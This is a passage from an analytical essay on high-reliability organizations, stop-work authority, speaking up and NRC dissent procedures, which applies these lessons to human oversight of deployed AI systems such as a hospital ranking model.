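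According to Bourrier's history, the research group wanted to understand how certain organizations managed a difficult technology, and never meant to test a large sample or give advice. Rochlin worried from early on that the label "high-reliability" claimed too much, and thought "reliability-seeking" might have been better. This is a fair defence of the researchers, but it doesn't support managers who treat their findings as a recipe.

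The selection was also narrower than the label suggests. *Organizing for Reliability* points out that the researchers studied subunits, which need not resemble the larger organizations around them. Around the time of the study, the carrier *Enterprise*, whose deck crew had a fine record, ran aground on Bishop Rock, off San Diego. Rochlin and colleagues suggest that an unusually demanding exercise may have contributed. They also note that the navigation bridge worked under more formal rules than the flight deck, and that Roberts thought it would benefit from similar freedom to intervene. One accident cannot establish that the deck's rule makes operations safer.

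Perrow also worried that the researchers had grown too close to the people they studied to judge them objectively. He and the political scientist Scott Sagan had worked mainly from documents, many written after something had gone wrong. Observers on a carrier see the skill that prevents ordinary accidents, but they are unlikely to be aboard for a rare disaster. Accident reports describe the disaster in detail and leave out the thousands of days when the same people coped.

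### Do complex systems fail anyway?

Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) turned these differences into a debate. He collected near misses with US nuclear weapons and argued that redundancy, the backup parts and extra checks that high-reliability organizations rely on, can make a system more complicated and its operators overconfident. The space shuttle *Challenger* had a backup rubber seal. This reassured its managers when they launched in cold weather in 1986, but both seals failed together, much as two reviewers can make the same mistake.

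La Porte denied that the two theories were rivals and described his group's work as a continuation of Perrow's, though Perrow disagreed. The dispute is hard to settle partly because both sides can cite the same facts, such as Sagan's near misses, which might be evidence of either good luck or effective defences.

Leveson and colleagues criticize both normal accident theory and high-reliability theory. Perrow classed aircraft and nuclear weapons among the complex, tightly coupled systems and manufacturing among the simpler ones. Yet airlines have very few accidents and no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident, while oil refineries and chemical plants, which count as manufacturing, have many accidents. Perrow conceded that he might have inferred how tightly coupled an industry was from its accident rate, which would make the argument circular.

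The Berkeley cases do not refute him either, because they are less tightly coupled than they look. Engineers divided the sky into sectors and kept aircraft far apart, so a controller has time to correct a mistake. A carrier in peacetime can delay its aircraft or divert them. The good records therefore have another possible explanation: the staff may be as skilled and attentive as the researchers found, but they also have time to act on what they notice. A software company that copied their meetings and slogans would not give its staff that time if its product acted within milliseconds.

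### Reliable parts in an unsafe system

Leveson and colleagues also argue that the theory confuses reliability with safety. A part is reliable if it does what its designers specified, and a system is safe if it avoids unacceptable losses. In 1999 the Mars Polar Lander crashed although every part had worked as specified. As expected, its legs produced a brief signal when they unfolded during the descent. The software treated this signal as a sign of landing, as its programmers had intended, and shut down the engines. Checking each part more carefully would not have helped, because the fault was in how the parts interacted.

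This criticism applies most strongly to redundancy. It applies less to the constant talk between units on a carrier, through which people can discover that two jobs conflict even when each looks correct alone. But it also raises a problem for deference to expertise. The people closest to the work know it in detail but may not know how their decisions will affect work elsewhere, and Leveson and colleagues note that operators who departed from procedure have caused accidents as well as prevented them.

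Leveson and colleagues argue that the Navy can trust its most junior sailors to stop a landing because they can abort a landing but cannot order one. The aircraft usually has plenty of empty sky to return to. Breaking off a landing is riskier at a busy airport, where pilots who did so have come too close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. Pilots still need the right to break off, so someone with a view of the whole airport has to arrange the runways and traffic to make it safe.

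### Should only such organizations run high-risk AI?

Dietterich, a computer scientist, applied these ideas to AI in 2018. He reasoned that a human organization deploys every AI system, and that powerful technology magnifies both the designers' mistakes and the organization's. He concluded that where errors could be catastrophic, people and machines together must work as a high-reliability organization. He cited the US Navy, which adopted such practices on cruisers with the highly automated Aegis defence system after one of them, the *Vincennes*, shot down an Iranian airliner.

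Dietterich concludes that nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organization cannot achieve high reliability. His example is a face recognition system that police in South Wales used at 15 public events. It helped catch 234 wanted people but also raised 2,451 false alarms, so about 91% of its alarms were wrong. Dietterich thinks a police force could manage this by having staff check every alarm and look for patterns in the errors, but an officer with the same software in a body camera could not do so while facing someone who may be armed. He would also have AI systems watch their human colleagues for overconfidence and complacency, and halt operations when they detect it. That would add another reviewer that could stop the system, including when there is no need to.

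The body-camera argument is persuasive. It requires only that someone have the time and information to catch the machine's errors, so it does not depend on the disputed theory. The broader demand, that only high-reliability organizations should use high-risk AI, is harder to apply. Researchers identified such organizations by their long safety records, and a company with a new AI system has no such record. A regulator would have to judge the company by its practices, without good evidence on which practices matter.

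Later writers have nevertheless moved in that direction. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) emphasizes that high-reliability organizations let people decide locally while holding everyone to common goals. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that outside auditors examine both whether an AI company has safety policies and whether it actively searches for hidden weaknesses. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to look beyond the policies. It concludes from the *Challenger* explosion, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes that an organization can comply fully with every safety process and still cause a catastrophe. This evidence has the opposite problem to the Berkeley group's, because three disasters cannot show how many organizations with the same weaknesses avoided one.

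Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, warn against treating a safety culture as something a company can install. They argue that permission to raise a concern matters only if the organization has agreed beforehand to treat the concern as decisive, rather than debating it each time. The Navy has made that agreement about landings, but a hospital would not have made it if it invited nurses to suspend its ranking model and then had a manager switch the model back on while they argued.

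### Carriers and AI systems

The Berkeley researchers said carriers had the least stable environment of the three they studied, whereas Leveson and colleagues stress how stable carriers are. Both are right, because a carrier's people change quickly while its equipment and tasks change slowly. New sailors can learn from experienced ones because the job is still much the same. Kroll and colleagues observe that software is built for requirements that change fast, and developers often record the reasons for a change haphazardly, if at all. Experience with last year's model may therefore be a poor guide to this year's.

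The Navy's history suggests how much this matters. It lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015, according to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*. In the decade after 1946, the Navy introduced jets and angled decks, and crews had to work out new procedures at sea. Better equipment surely accounts for some of the later improvement, and the totals also depend on how many aircraft were flying. Still, organizations that deploy AI today may be more like the Navy of 1954 than the one the Berkeley group admired.

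Hazards on a flight deck are also easy to see, whereas an AI system can do harm for months while appearing to work. Kroll and colleagues describe a model that used patients' past health costs to estimate how ill they were and allocated extra care to those at high risk. Black patients had lower costs than others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Its developers missed the problem even though they were worried about bias. A nurse with the authority to stop the model would not have seen an emergency in any single patient's score.

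A stop rule only helps with faults that people notice. Suppose, as in the hospital example, that nurses notice 80% of faults and report half of those. If the reports then go through an escalation path that can fail at later steps, 12% of faults get timely action. If nurses could suspend the ranking immediately, they would stop 40%. A promise not to punish mistakes might raise that to 72% by persuading nurses to act on nine in ten of the faults they notice. But if nurses notice a hidden fault only 5% of the time, the rule can stop it at most 5% of the time. Someone would have to compare outcomes across groups of patients to find such faults.

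Finally, how safe it is to stop a system depends on the situation people are left in. An aborted landing puts an aircraft back in open sky, but halting a surgical robot halfway through an operation could be more dangerous than letting it finish. Suspending the dialysis ranking is closer to aborting a landing, because after a nurse suspends it, the ward can go back to having staff decide whom to see first, as long as it still has enough people who know how to do that.

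## Do people stop unsafe work or speak up when they are allowed to?

Many companies in hazardous industries let any worker stop unsafe work, much as the US Navy does on its flight decks, and regulators often recommend or require such policies. How often workers use this authority varies widely. Maintenance crews at one water utility stopped jobs on most days. Everyone on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig had the authority, but nobody used it on the day the rig exploded in April 2010.

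A worker who notices a problem can stop the job without anyone else's agreement, but if they speak up instead, they still have to persuade a listener.

### A water utility where stopping was routine

*Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) describes three months of fieldwork at a water utility. Its findings come mostly from days that Havinga spent with six maintenance crews, ten operators in total, who repaired burst mains, leaks and blocked sewers. He rode in their trucks, watched them work and asked about their decisions. In *How are stop work decisions made?*, an episode of the podcast The Safety of Work, he recalls that he had come to study how the utility's safety rules affected daily work, and became interested in stopping work after overhearing two fairly new operators discuss when to hand a job on.

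The study counts a stop-work decision whenever a crew considered not finishing a job at the assigned time with its usual members, or decided not to. Operators working alone handed over all or part of almost half their jobs. Two-person crews with an excavator stopped less often, but still more than once a week on average. Usually the crew returned the job to the scheduling office and explained what the next crew would need. The job might need different tools or more people, run past the end of the shift, or cut off water to many households around dinner time.

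The operators were looking for the best way to get the job done and did not regard these stops as safety decisions. New operators learned when to hand a job over as part of learning the trade. Many of the stops made the work safer, since a job that is easier with a bigger crew is often less dangerous. But a crew that postpones a repair until after dinner is being considerate to customers, so "almost half" is not the rate at which these operators stopped because of danger.

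The utility also had checklists for hazardous tasks. Crews had to confirm each precaution before starting, and were supposed to cancel the job if they could not meet a requirement, unless they got special permission. All but one crew said that a checklist they had filled in that day contained an impossible requirement. Some ticked the item anyway, while others left it blank or marked it with a cross, but they all did the work in much the same way. They reasoned that the next crew would have the same tools and face the same conditions, so stopping would only delay the job. Vehicle inspections had a similar problem. One operator said that thoroughly checking the truck, trailer and excavator could take two hours of every shift.

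Havinga saw only one job stopped because of a requirement on the checklist. An operator realized that his job was inside a rail corridor and told the scheduling office that it needed a railway observer. He knew the rule without opening the checklist. Stopping improved safety here because the next crew could have an observer with them.

The utility responded better to reasons about single jobs than to reasons about its rules. An operator could change how a particular leak was repaired with one phone call, but the impossible items stayed on the checklists. Havinga and colleagues take this as a sign that crews were not raising every problem they knew about. In the terms used for the hospital's ranking model, crews could easily make overrides but hardly ever produced a system change.

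The study covered one organization and ten operators, and did not measure whether stopping work reduced accidents. Havinga also says on The Safety of Work that difficult stop-work decisions probably exist in every organization. He claims that safety policies concentrate on these and overlook many easy ones.

### What workers say about formal schemes

Stopping unsafe work seems much harder when researchers ask workers about it than when they watch them work. *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done* (Weber, MacGregor and colleagues, 2018) draws on ten focus groups with workers in the liquefied petroleum gas industry and concludes that stopping depends on circumstances as well as a worker's willingness. According to Havinga and colleagues' summary of the results, workers worried about how others would react and whether anyone would believe them, and job security affected their decisions.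 A written policy helped because workers could cite it as their reason for stopping.

Greenshields (2017) is more pessimistic in the master's thesis *Why Formal Stop Work Schemes Do Not Work*. Greenshields interviewed six people with experience of safety-critical industries in Western Canada, who described formal schemes as well-meant but counterproductive because stopping work brought bureaucracy and possibly a reprimand. They said that casual warnings to co-workers standing in the wrong place kept people safe instead.

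Six interviews can show how a formal scheme might backfire, but not how often it does. The differences between the three studies may also come from their methods. People in a focus group about stopping work for safety are likely to remember confrontations and forget routine decisions, such as sending a job back for a bigger excavator. David Provan, one of the focus group researchers, says on the podcast that his team never observed a stop-work decision as it happened.

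Like the water crews' phone calls, Greenshields's informal warnings may never reach the people who could remove the hazard if nobody records it. A shout can still save a colleague's hand when a form would be too slow.

### Toyota's line-stop cord

The cord above Toyota's assembly lines is probably the best-known stop-work device. In the company's own description, quoted in Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026), pulling the cord lights a numbered lamp that calls a supervisor to the worker's station, and the line keeps moving until it reaches a "fixed position", the point at which one complete job ends. Lean Blog's *Thirty Years Later, “Keep the Line Running” Is Still the Message* (2026) explains that the line doesn't stop if the supervisor and the worker can solve the problem before then.

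This arrangement avoids much of the trade-off between missed hazards and false stops. Any worker can pull the cord, so the organization hears about problems that only one person has noticed. A mistaken pull usually leads to no more than a short visit from the supervisor. If nobody comes, the line stops. On an ordinary escalation path, the system keeps running while a concern goes unanswered, so a manager can defeat an objection just by being too busy to respond.

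The figures for how often workers pull the cord are often repeated but not well established. According to Lean Blog, the BBC reported in the late 2000s that workers pulled the cord roughly 2,000 times a week at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, and about twice a week at Ford's new truck factory in Dearborn, Michigan. Gemba Academy, a training firm, cites the Kentucky plant's virtual tour for a figure of 5,000 pulls a day, which is more than twelve times the BBC's number if the plant works a five-day week. At an output of 2,000 vehicles a day, Gemba Academy's figure would mean 2.5 pulls per vehicle, while the BBC's would mean one pull for every five vehicles. The two sources may be describing different years, or only one may be counting certain calls for help.

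Even the lower Toyota figure is about a thousand times the Ford figure, and counting errors are unlikely to explain the whole difference. The difference is strong evidence that workers at the Toyota plant used the cord while workers at the Ford plant rarely did. It is much weaker evidence that the cord makes better cars, because the plants differed in many other ways.

The cord also needs people who are free to answer it. Lean Blog (2012) describes a visit to a Toyota plant with about one team leader for every eight workers, where a leader arrived within seconds of a pull. In an anonymous 2019 review, an employee at a West Virginia plant run by Hino, a truck maker that belonged to Toyota, wrote that team leaders were usually filling in for missing workers and could not help. The review is thin evidence about Hino, but if no leader is free, nearly every pull stops the line, and workers will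 soon learn to hesitate before pulling.

### Deepwater Horizon

On April 20, 2010, the crew of the Deepwater Horizon was sealing the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico so that the rig could leave. Gas escaped from the well and exploded, killing eleven people, and almost five million barrels of oil flowed into the sea over the next 87 days. BP was responsible for the well, Transocean owned the rig, and Halliburton had cemented the well.

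All three companies had stop-work policies. Transocean's required every employee to interrupt an operation to prevent an incident. According to the official panel's report on the blowout, published by BSEE, the US regulator of offshore drilling safety, every witness who testified to the panel knew about the authority to stop work. BSEE's director, Bromwich (2011), told Congress in *Gulf Coast Oil Spill Investigation Report* that the crew could have invoked it for a number of reasons, but nobody did.

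The clearest opportunity came during a test of the cement at the bottom of the well. The test showed a pressure difference between two pipes, a serious sign that the cement might have failed. The crew discussed it, ran a second test and attributed the difference to a "bladder effect", a theory that later proved unfounded. At about 7:45 p.m. they concluded that the well had passed. They realized only at 9:42 that oil and gas were flowing into it, and the first explosion came seven minutes later.

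The official report lists the crew's failure to stop work as a contributing cause of the blowout. It also says the panel found no evidence that crew members were aware of the multiple anomalies on April 19 and 20. These findings are in tension, because people cannot stop work over a danger they have not recognized. The US Chemical Safety Board's *Macondo Investigation Report Volume 4* (2016) similarly calls stop-work rules in general a weak substitute for involving workers in preventing major accidents.

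There is plenty of evidence that the crew lacked the knowledge to recognize the danger. BP had not told Transocean how much several of its decisions had increased the risk. In March 2010, the crew took at least half an hour to notice an earlier inflow into the well, and Transocean had not finished investigating that event by the day of the explosion. A Lloyd's Register audit that March found that frontline crews "don't always know what they don't know." But it also found a strong team culture on the rig and high trust between crews. If the auditors were right, a general fear of speaking up does not convincingly explain what happened.

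The crew did notice the pressure difference, so ignorance does not explain everything either. One of BP's supervisors on the rig mentioned the odd test results to a BP engineer, and the panel named the engineer's failure to investigate or resolve them as a possible contributing cause. In that instance somebody spoke up, and the failure came afterwards, in judging what the results meant.

Money may have affected that judgement. BP's work on the well was more than $58 million over budget, and 12 of the 13 performance evaluations the panel examined used cost savings as a measure. At Transocean, cost-related items determined 60% of rig employees' bonuses and safety determined 20%. The panel thought this created conflicting priorities, though it found no evidence that Transocean directly rewarded anyone for putting off maintenance. Permission to stop work removes only one obstacle, and on this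 rig the bigger ones seem to have been noticing the danger and interpreting it correctly.

### Speaking up to someone more senior

Junior staff often cannot stop an operation themselves and have to challenge the person in charge. Researchers have studied this most closely in aviation and medicine. In *Silence That May Kill* (2012), the psychologists Nadine Bienefeld and Gudela Grote surveyed 1,751 pilots and cabin crew at a European airline. Respondents said they had spoken up in only about half of the situations where they had a safety concern. Their reasons for staying silent included fear of damaging a working relationship and fear of punishment.

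The result happens to match the illustrative value of 0.5 for speaking up in the hospital example, but it comes from one airline and relies on people's memories of their own behaviour. People may remember raising an alarm better than letting a doubt pass, in which case the true rate would be lower. The survey also cannot show how many of the unspoken concerns were correct.

Simulators let researchers create a concern and watch what people do about it. Pian-Smith and colleagues, in *Teaching Residents the Two-Challenge Rule* (2009), put 40 trainee anaesthetists through a simulated operation in which a surgeon, a senior anaesthetist and a nurse each gave them something to object to. They then taught the trainees a rule borrowed from aviation: challenge a questionable decision, challenge it again if the answer is unsatisfactory, and then take action. The trainees also practised stating what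 they had seen and asking about the other person's reasoning. In a second simulation, they challenged the surgeon and the senior anaesthetist more often and more skilfully, but their challenges to the nurse did not improve.

The study had no untrained comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice, or from the trainees working out that the exercise was about challenging people. Raemer and colleagues included such a group in *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* (2016), a randomized trial with 71 practising anaesthetists. About half attended a 50-minute workshop on speaking up before their simulated operation. They did not challenge a surgeon, a nurse or a fellow anaesthetist reliably more often than the others did. Participants said they had held back because they were unsure whether there was a problem, respected the other person's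 experience, or expected repercussions.

The trial makes a dramatic improvement from the workshop unlikely, but a modest one is still possible. With about 35 people in each group, a trial that counts who speaks up has an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 80%, but only about a 25% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 65%. Practising doctors may also have firmer habits than trainees, so the two studies do not necessarily conflict.

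A systematic review by O'Donovan and McAuliffe (2020) examined 14 attempts to help health-care staff speak up or feel safe doing so. The results were mixed, and few of the studies measured success objectively. The reviewers doubted that education alone could change such deeply rooted habits.

### From the simulator to the accident rate

Early courses in crew resource management, which trains aircrews to communicate and make decisions together, put a lot of emphasis on assertiveness. Havinga and colleagues cite evidence that some of these courses made people more willing to challenge superiors during training. They add that reviews have not found that crew resource management as a whole improves safety, in aviation or elsewhere.

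One reason could be that speaking up is easier in a simulator than at work. Participants know that something will go wrong, and they are unlikely to face the same surgeon next week or ask that surgeon for a reference. At work, most shifts contain no emergency and the first sign of trouble is usually ambiguous, so even someone who knows how to challenge a colleague has to recognize when to do it.

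Training people to speak up also does not change how others respond to them. Research that Havinga and colleagues cite found that speaking up depends on the listener, the group's general climate and the organization's policies, as well as on the speaker. If a captain never acts on a first officer's concerns, raising them more often does not make the flight safer.

The lack of evidence also doesn't rule out a worthwhile benefit, because chance variation in accident counts could easily hide one. Suppose that silence contributes to one accident in five, that training halves the silence, and that captains respond correctly to half of the new warnings. The training would then prevent 5% of accidents. An industry with 100 accidents a year could expect 95, but chance alone typically moves a count of that size by about 10 from one year to the next. Researchers would need about 60 years of records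 before the training and another 60 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, even if nothing else changed. For the same reason, a fall in one company's accident count is weak evidence that its training worked.

### Conditions that make people more likely to act

At the water utility, crews found it easiest to stop when somebody else could finish the job properly. If the work was urgent and no replacement crew was available, they generally carried on. They also disliked leaving once they had dug a hole, because the next crew would have to dig it again or the public would have to walk round it. Havinga suggests creating dedicated teams for foreseeable hazards, such as one that takes over any job involving asbestos. A crew that found asbestos would then hand the job to the team responsible for it, which would hardly feel like stopping.

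This suggests that the hospital should prepare a substitute before anyone needs it. A nurse who doubts the model's ranking of dialysis patients will find it much easier to suspend the ranking if the kidney team already has its own way of deciding whom to see first. Otherwise, suspending it gives a busy ward another problem to solve.

Workers also need a superior who takes them seriously. The water operators mentioned this more than any other general factor. One of them dismissed the company's "zero harm" slogan as a motto, but said that people did listen when someone stopped because a job felt unsafe. The scheduling office accepted crews' assessments without having to be convinced.

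Organizations that want to learn from mistakes usually ask people to explain their concerns openly, but having to explain a stop discourages people from making one. Havinga treats this conflict as an open research question. He also points out that experienced workers often cannot say exactly why something seems wrong. An organization could reduce the conflict by asking for the explanation later. The nurse would suspend the ranking without justifying it, and an analyst would then review the cases with her to find out what had worried her.

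Fear of punishment is the most obvious deterrent. In 2012 an explosion killed several workers on an oil platform owned by Black Elk Energy, also in the Gulf of Mexico. All 24 people on board worked for contractors. According to the Chemical Safety Board, the regulator's investigation found that fear of losing their jobs had kept contractors from stopping the work. Workers at the Tosco Avon refinery in California told the board's investigators that they felt pressure not to stop work because of the cost. The water operators, by contrast, knew of colleagues who had stopped because of fatigue and had not suffered for it, which probably reassured them more than a written promise would have.

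None of these workplace studies assigned the conditions at random. A company that listens to its workers and does not punish false stops may also have better equipment and more staff, which could explain some of the workers' willingness to stop. But the same conditions appear in quite different settings, and the Navy's rule for its flight decks also excluded penalties.

### When the right becomes a duty

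In 2013 the US regulator added stop-work authority to its rules for offshore operators. Operators' safety programmes must authorize and require everyone to stop work that poses an imminent danger to people or the environment. Under the rule, people may stop work "without fear of reprisal". Work may resume when a designated person decides that the danger has passed.

The Chemical Safety Board objects that this protects workers who stop but not those who continue. If there is an accident, a company can ask why nobody stopped the job, and anyone who was present may appear to have broken a rule. Workers therefore risk criticism if they stop and blame if they carry on. Havinga and colleagues note that companies often have workers sign a pledge to stop unsafe work, which the company can later use to hold them accountable. The official report on Deepwater Horizon shows how easily workers can be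 blamed. It counts the crew's failure to stop among the causes, while saying there was no evidence that they knew what was going wrong.

A duty can also discourage people from looking for danger. If workers are more likely to get in trouble for ignoring a hazard than for never having seen it, they can best protect themselves by staying away from doubtful activities. The board warns of this, and expects a badly designed scheme to reduce reporting and make workers defensive.

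The best argument for a duty to stop unsafe work is that workers find it easier to tell an impatient supervisor that they have to stop than that they have decided to. Workers in the focus groups valued having a policy to point to. But a clear written right to stop might give them much of the same protection, because supervisors have little to gain from arguing if they know the company backs any worker who stops.

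The board prefers the approach in Britain and Norway. British offshore regulations give safety representatives certain functions but state that these functions impose no duty on them. In Norway, a safety representative may halt dangerous work and is not liable for the company's losses. These provisions show that the law can grant the power to stop work without making someone answerable for not using it. They apply to workers' elected representatives, so they are not direct evidence of what would happen if every worker had the same protection.

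The board also objects to the word "imminent". Drilling relies on several barriers so that if one fails, another still holds. The board argues that losing a critical barrier should be enough to justify a stop, even when there is no immediate danger. If people have to wait until danger is imminent, they will have the least time left to act.

In November 2017 the Chemical Safety Board voted three to one to withdraw its recommendation that the regulator strengthen workers' participation and protect them from retaliation (Barab, 2017, *CSB withdraws Deepwater Horizon worker participation recommendations*). In its explanation, the board still called stop-work authority and effective protection for whistleblowers vital, but said it had most likely addressed the recommendation to the wrong recipient (Chemical Safety Board, 2017).

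A hospital that gave its nurses a duty to suspend a faulty ranking would face the same difficulty. If a dialysis patient died, an investigator could ask why the ward nurse had not suspended the ranking, even if she could not have seen the model's error from the bedside. She would be safer from blame without the authority, so she has good reason to be wary of accepting it unless the hospital promises not to treat every missed fault as her failure to act.

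## Do formal dissent procedures change decisions?

Unlike stop-work authority, which lets a nurse suspend a ranking before explaining why, formal dissent requires her to explain her objection in writing first, and the organization can still go ahead. A hospital's decision to buy a ranking model is usually a document that several people must approve, and any of them could dissent in this way.

A dissent can change the decision. It can also improve only the reasoning behind it, for instance by making managers correct an error in their analysis or explain why they accept a risk. Or it can just go on file. Only a changed decision would help the dialysis patients immediately, though a dissent on file may be useful in a later investigation. Organizations tend to publish how many people dissented and how they felt about it, but neither figure shows which effect occurred.

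### Two procedures at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects the country's nuclear plants, has two formal procedures for staff dissent. Staff can use non-concurrence to object to a draft the agency has not yet issued, and a "differing professional opinion" to object to a position it has already adopted. The NRC sped up both procedures in March 2026, but nearly all the evidence about them comes from the slower versions.

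Before an important NRC document goes out, the people who wrote or reviewed it sign to show that they concur. Any of them may refuse under the NRC's non-concurrence rules (NRC, 2020), normally after trying to settle the matter informally. The objector fills in a form with her reasons and a proposed alternative, and her supervisor adds comments. A coordinator then agrees on a summary of the issues with her, consults the others involved and, if she has asked for a written answer, drafts one. The form goes back to everyone who had to concur, and some may now withdraw their approval. A senior manager above the person who will sign the document then decides what to do about the objection.

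A non-concurrence normally keeps the document unsigned until the manager decides on the objection. It therefore works like a temporary veto, which the manager can end by rejecting the objection.

The NRC's (2023) rules for differing professional opinions are more elaborate. The objector submits a written statement of the agency's position, her own view, and the consequences of ignoring it, and can suggest reviewers. A programme manager screens the statement and may try to broker an agreement. If that fails, the NRC appoints a panel, normally of three people, including one of the objector's suggested reviewers if she named any. The chair usually comes from a different office, and nobody on the panel should have authority over the objector or, as far as possible, have helped to form the disputed position. The panel investigates and writes a report. The head of the office that produced the position,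 or a deputy, then decides and explains the decision in writing. An employee who is still dissatisfied can appeal to the NRC's executive director for operations or, for some offices, to the commissioners who lead the agency. Contractors can file an opinion but cannot appeal or use non-concurrence.

The panel is fairly independent, but it only gives advice, and the manager who decides usually runs the office whose position is in dispute. The main restraint on that manager is that the objector receives the panel's report, so a manager who rejects the advice must justify this to someone who has read it.

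The NRC aimed to decide a dissent within 135 business days: 10 for screening, 10 for attempting an informal agreement, 10 for setting up the panel, 75 for the panel's report and 30 for the decision. An employee then had 15 days to appeal, and the agency aimed to decide the appeal within 77. Even if everyone met the deadlines, a dissent that went through every stage could take 227 business days, or most of a year. Senior officials could act sooner if there seemed to be an immediate danger.

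### How often does the decision change?

NRC staff filed 28 differing professional opinions between 2004 and 2014, and the agency had decided 24 of them when it published these figures. By 2026, staff were using the two procedures a combined total of about ten times a year or less, while the agency made thousands of decisions.

Low use can mean that supervisors settle most disagreements in conversation, or that people are afraid to file. In *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), an internal review of both procedures, the people interviewed widely agreed that the number of cases can rise or fall for good or bad reasons. The same is true of how often dissenters win. If informal discussion resolves the clear mistakes, the formal cases will be those where managers have already heard and rejected the argument.

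The NRC's own reviews suggest that it did not track how often dissenters won. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Non-Concurrence Process* (2010) found that the agency did not routinely collect or review its experience with the procedure, and that it tracked and filed forms inconsistently. The auditors interviewed 43 people who had filed or handled a non-concurrence, and 70% misunderstood their rights or responsibilities. The agency's whole dissent programme had a budget of $3,000 that year, plus the equivalent of one and a half staff for the two procedures. Eight years later, Harrison was still recommending that the NRC track which dissents had "made a positive difference".

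Nuke Power Talk's *NRC and the Non-Concurrence Process* (2014), a blog post defending the procedure, says that some non-concurrences have changed the agency's direction but that the original decision often stands. It gives no figures, but the agency could get a rough count from its own forms. Under the 2020 rules, the cover sheet records whether the objector finally concurred, agreed with some of the changes but kept objecting, or kept objecting without such agreement. It also records whether anyone withdrew the document.

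Even an accurate count of changed decisions would not show whether the right dissents succeeded. Suppose staff file ten dissents in a year and two of them are correct. A perfect procedure and one that picked two dissents at random would each change two decisions, but the random one would pick only 0.4 correct dissents on average. To tell the two procedures apart, someone independent would have to judge the merits of each case, perhaps years later when more is known.

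For now, the main evidence of an effect is the opinion of the people who dissented. In the assessment it described in 2014, the NRC surveyed the 12 current employees who had filed differing professional opinions, and nine replied. All nine said managers had heard their views, and seven said the process had added value to the final decision. That is a good result from people who had disagreed with their employer strongly enough to file. But the survey missed anyone who had left, and "added value" could mean either a different decision or a better explanation of the same one.

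A recent case shows how hard it is for outsiders to identify a dissent's effect. In a staff paper proposing changes to reactor inspections, the NRC mentioned that staff had considered a non-concurrence about how inspectors decide which problems are more than minor. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), a law firm article, reports that in March 2026 the commissioners approved a staff proposal on the inspection programme and gave directions for revising the criteria inspectors use to make that decision. The objection may have influenced those directions, or the commissioners may have had other reasons, and the order of events doesn't show which.

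### What happened to the people who objected?

A dissent procedure also affects whether people speak up next time. The NRC's survey of people who had used non-concurrence was much less favorable than its survey of opinion authors. According to Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent*, 75% reported poor performance reviews afterwards, 63% felt excluded from work activities, 25% reported verbal abuse, and 25% reported being passed over for promotion. Only 32% said the agency had fully considered their views before deciding.

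These percentages may not all describe the same group. Six, five and two people out of eight would give 75%, 63% and 25% after rounding, but no number out of eight gives 32%. The figures on career harm could therefore come from just eight people who had already said they suffered for objecting. Nuke Power Talk also notes that the sample was very small and that unhappy people are more likely to answer such surveys. Still, Government Executive reports that the inspector general's office substantiated several of the complaints about performance reviews, so at least some of the harm was real.

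The two surveys' results may differ because they covered different procedures. A non-concurrence holds up a document that colleagues want to issue, and the objector's supervisor has to comment on the objection. A differing professional opinion goes to a panel of relative outsiders after the document is finished, which may cause less resentment. With so few respondents, the difference could also be due to chance.

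Most employees have never used either procedure, so what they expect to happen if they did matters too. In an agency-wide survey that the NRC cited in 2014, only 15% said they would be unwilling to file a differing professional opinion. But 18% thought filing one could affect their careers, and another 46% were unsure.

In *Chillin’ at the NRC*, Lochbaum (2015) compared such answers with a survey at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant that the NRC had kept shut partly because of the plant's poor safety culture. At Davis-Besse, 70% of workers felt free to raise concerns with management. At the NRC, 69% were willing to use the dissent procedures. Lochbaum, who wrote for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, argued that the NRC tolerated conditions in its own offices that it punished in the industry. But the two surveys asked different questions, and talking to a manager is a smaller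 step than filing a formal dissent, so the comparison makes the NRC look somewhat worse than it should.

In January 2018 Renee Pedersen, who had managed both procedures for years, completed a study of reprisals at the agency. *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (Lochbaum, 2018) reports its main figures. In 2015, 68% of employees said they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation, and 20% had heard of someone who got a negative reaction within the past year for raising a differing view. Pedersen found there may have been five reports of reprisal in three years, which is very few for an agency with about three thousand staff but could be a substantial share of the people who formally dissent.

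The study also included a 2016 survey in which every respondent who had submitted a differing professional opinion reported negative consequences. Lochbaum points out that every answer was either 0% or 100%, so there may have been only one reply.

### "Viable" dissents

Harrison's review explained the purpose of the procedures most clearly. It defined a "viable" differing view as one that, "under the right conditions", would substantially change a decision, a position, or the basis for either. The agency can fail because someone with a viable view doesn't raise it, or because they raise it and nothing changes. In the nurse's five steps, the first is a failure to speak, and the second is a failure to reach the right person or to judge correctly.

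The definition sensibly counts better reasoning as a success even when the decision stays the same. But it is hard to apply, because it requires knowing what would have happened under the right conditions, and nobody can count the viable views that people kept to themselves.

The review collected more than 400 concerns about the procedures from interviews, comments and earlier assessments. People who had filed dissents worried mostly about effectiveness, such as whether reviewers were objective, while the managers who decided the cases worried mostly about efficiency. Harrison said reconciling these concerns was the project's biggest challenge. He recommended that the NRC keep the procedures open to everyone currently eligible but spend less time on less important cases. He also proposed an ombudsman skilled in resolving conflicts, because people seemed less willing to file if they expected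 a bad experience.

Many of those he interviewed agreed that the NRC would in theory keep both procedures even if no dissent ever changed anything, because it valued giving staff a formal hearing. Such a hearing may well be worth having for its own sake, but a procedure that never changed a decision or its basis would not qualify as a channel.

### The 2026 reform

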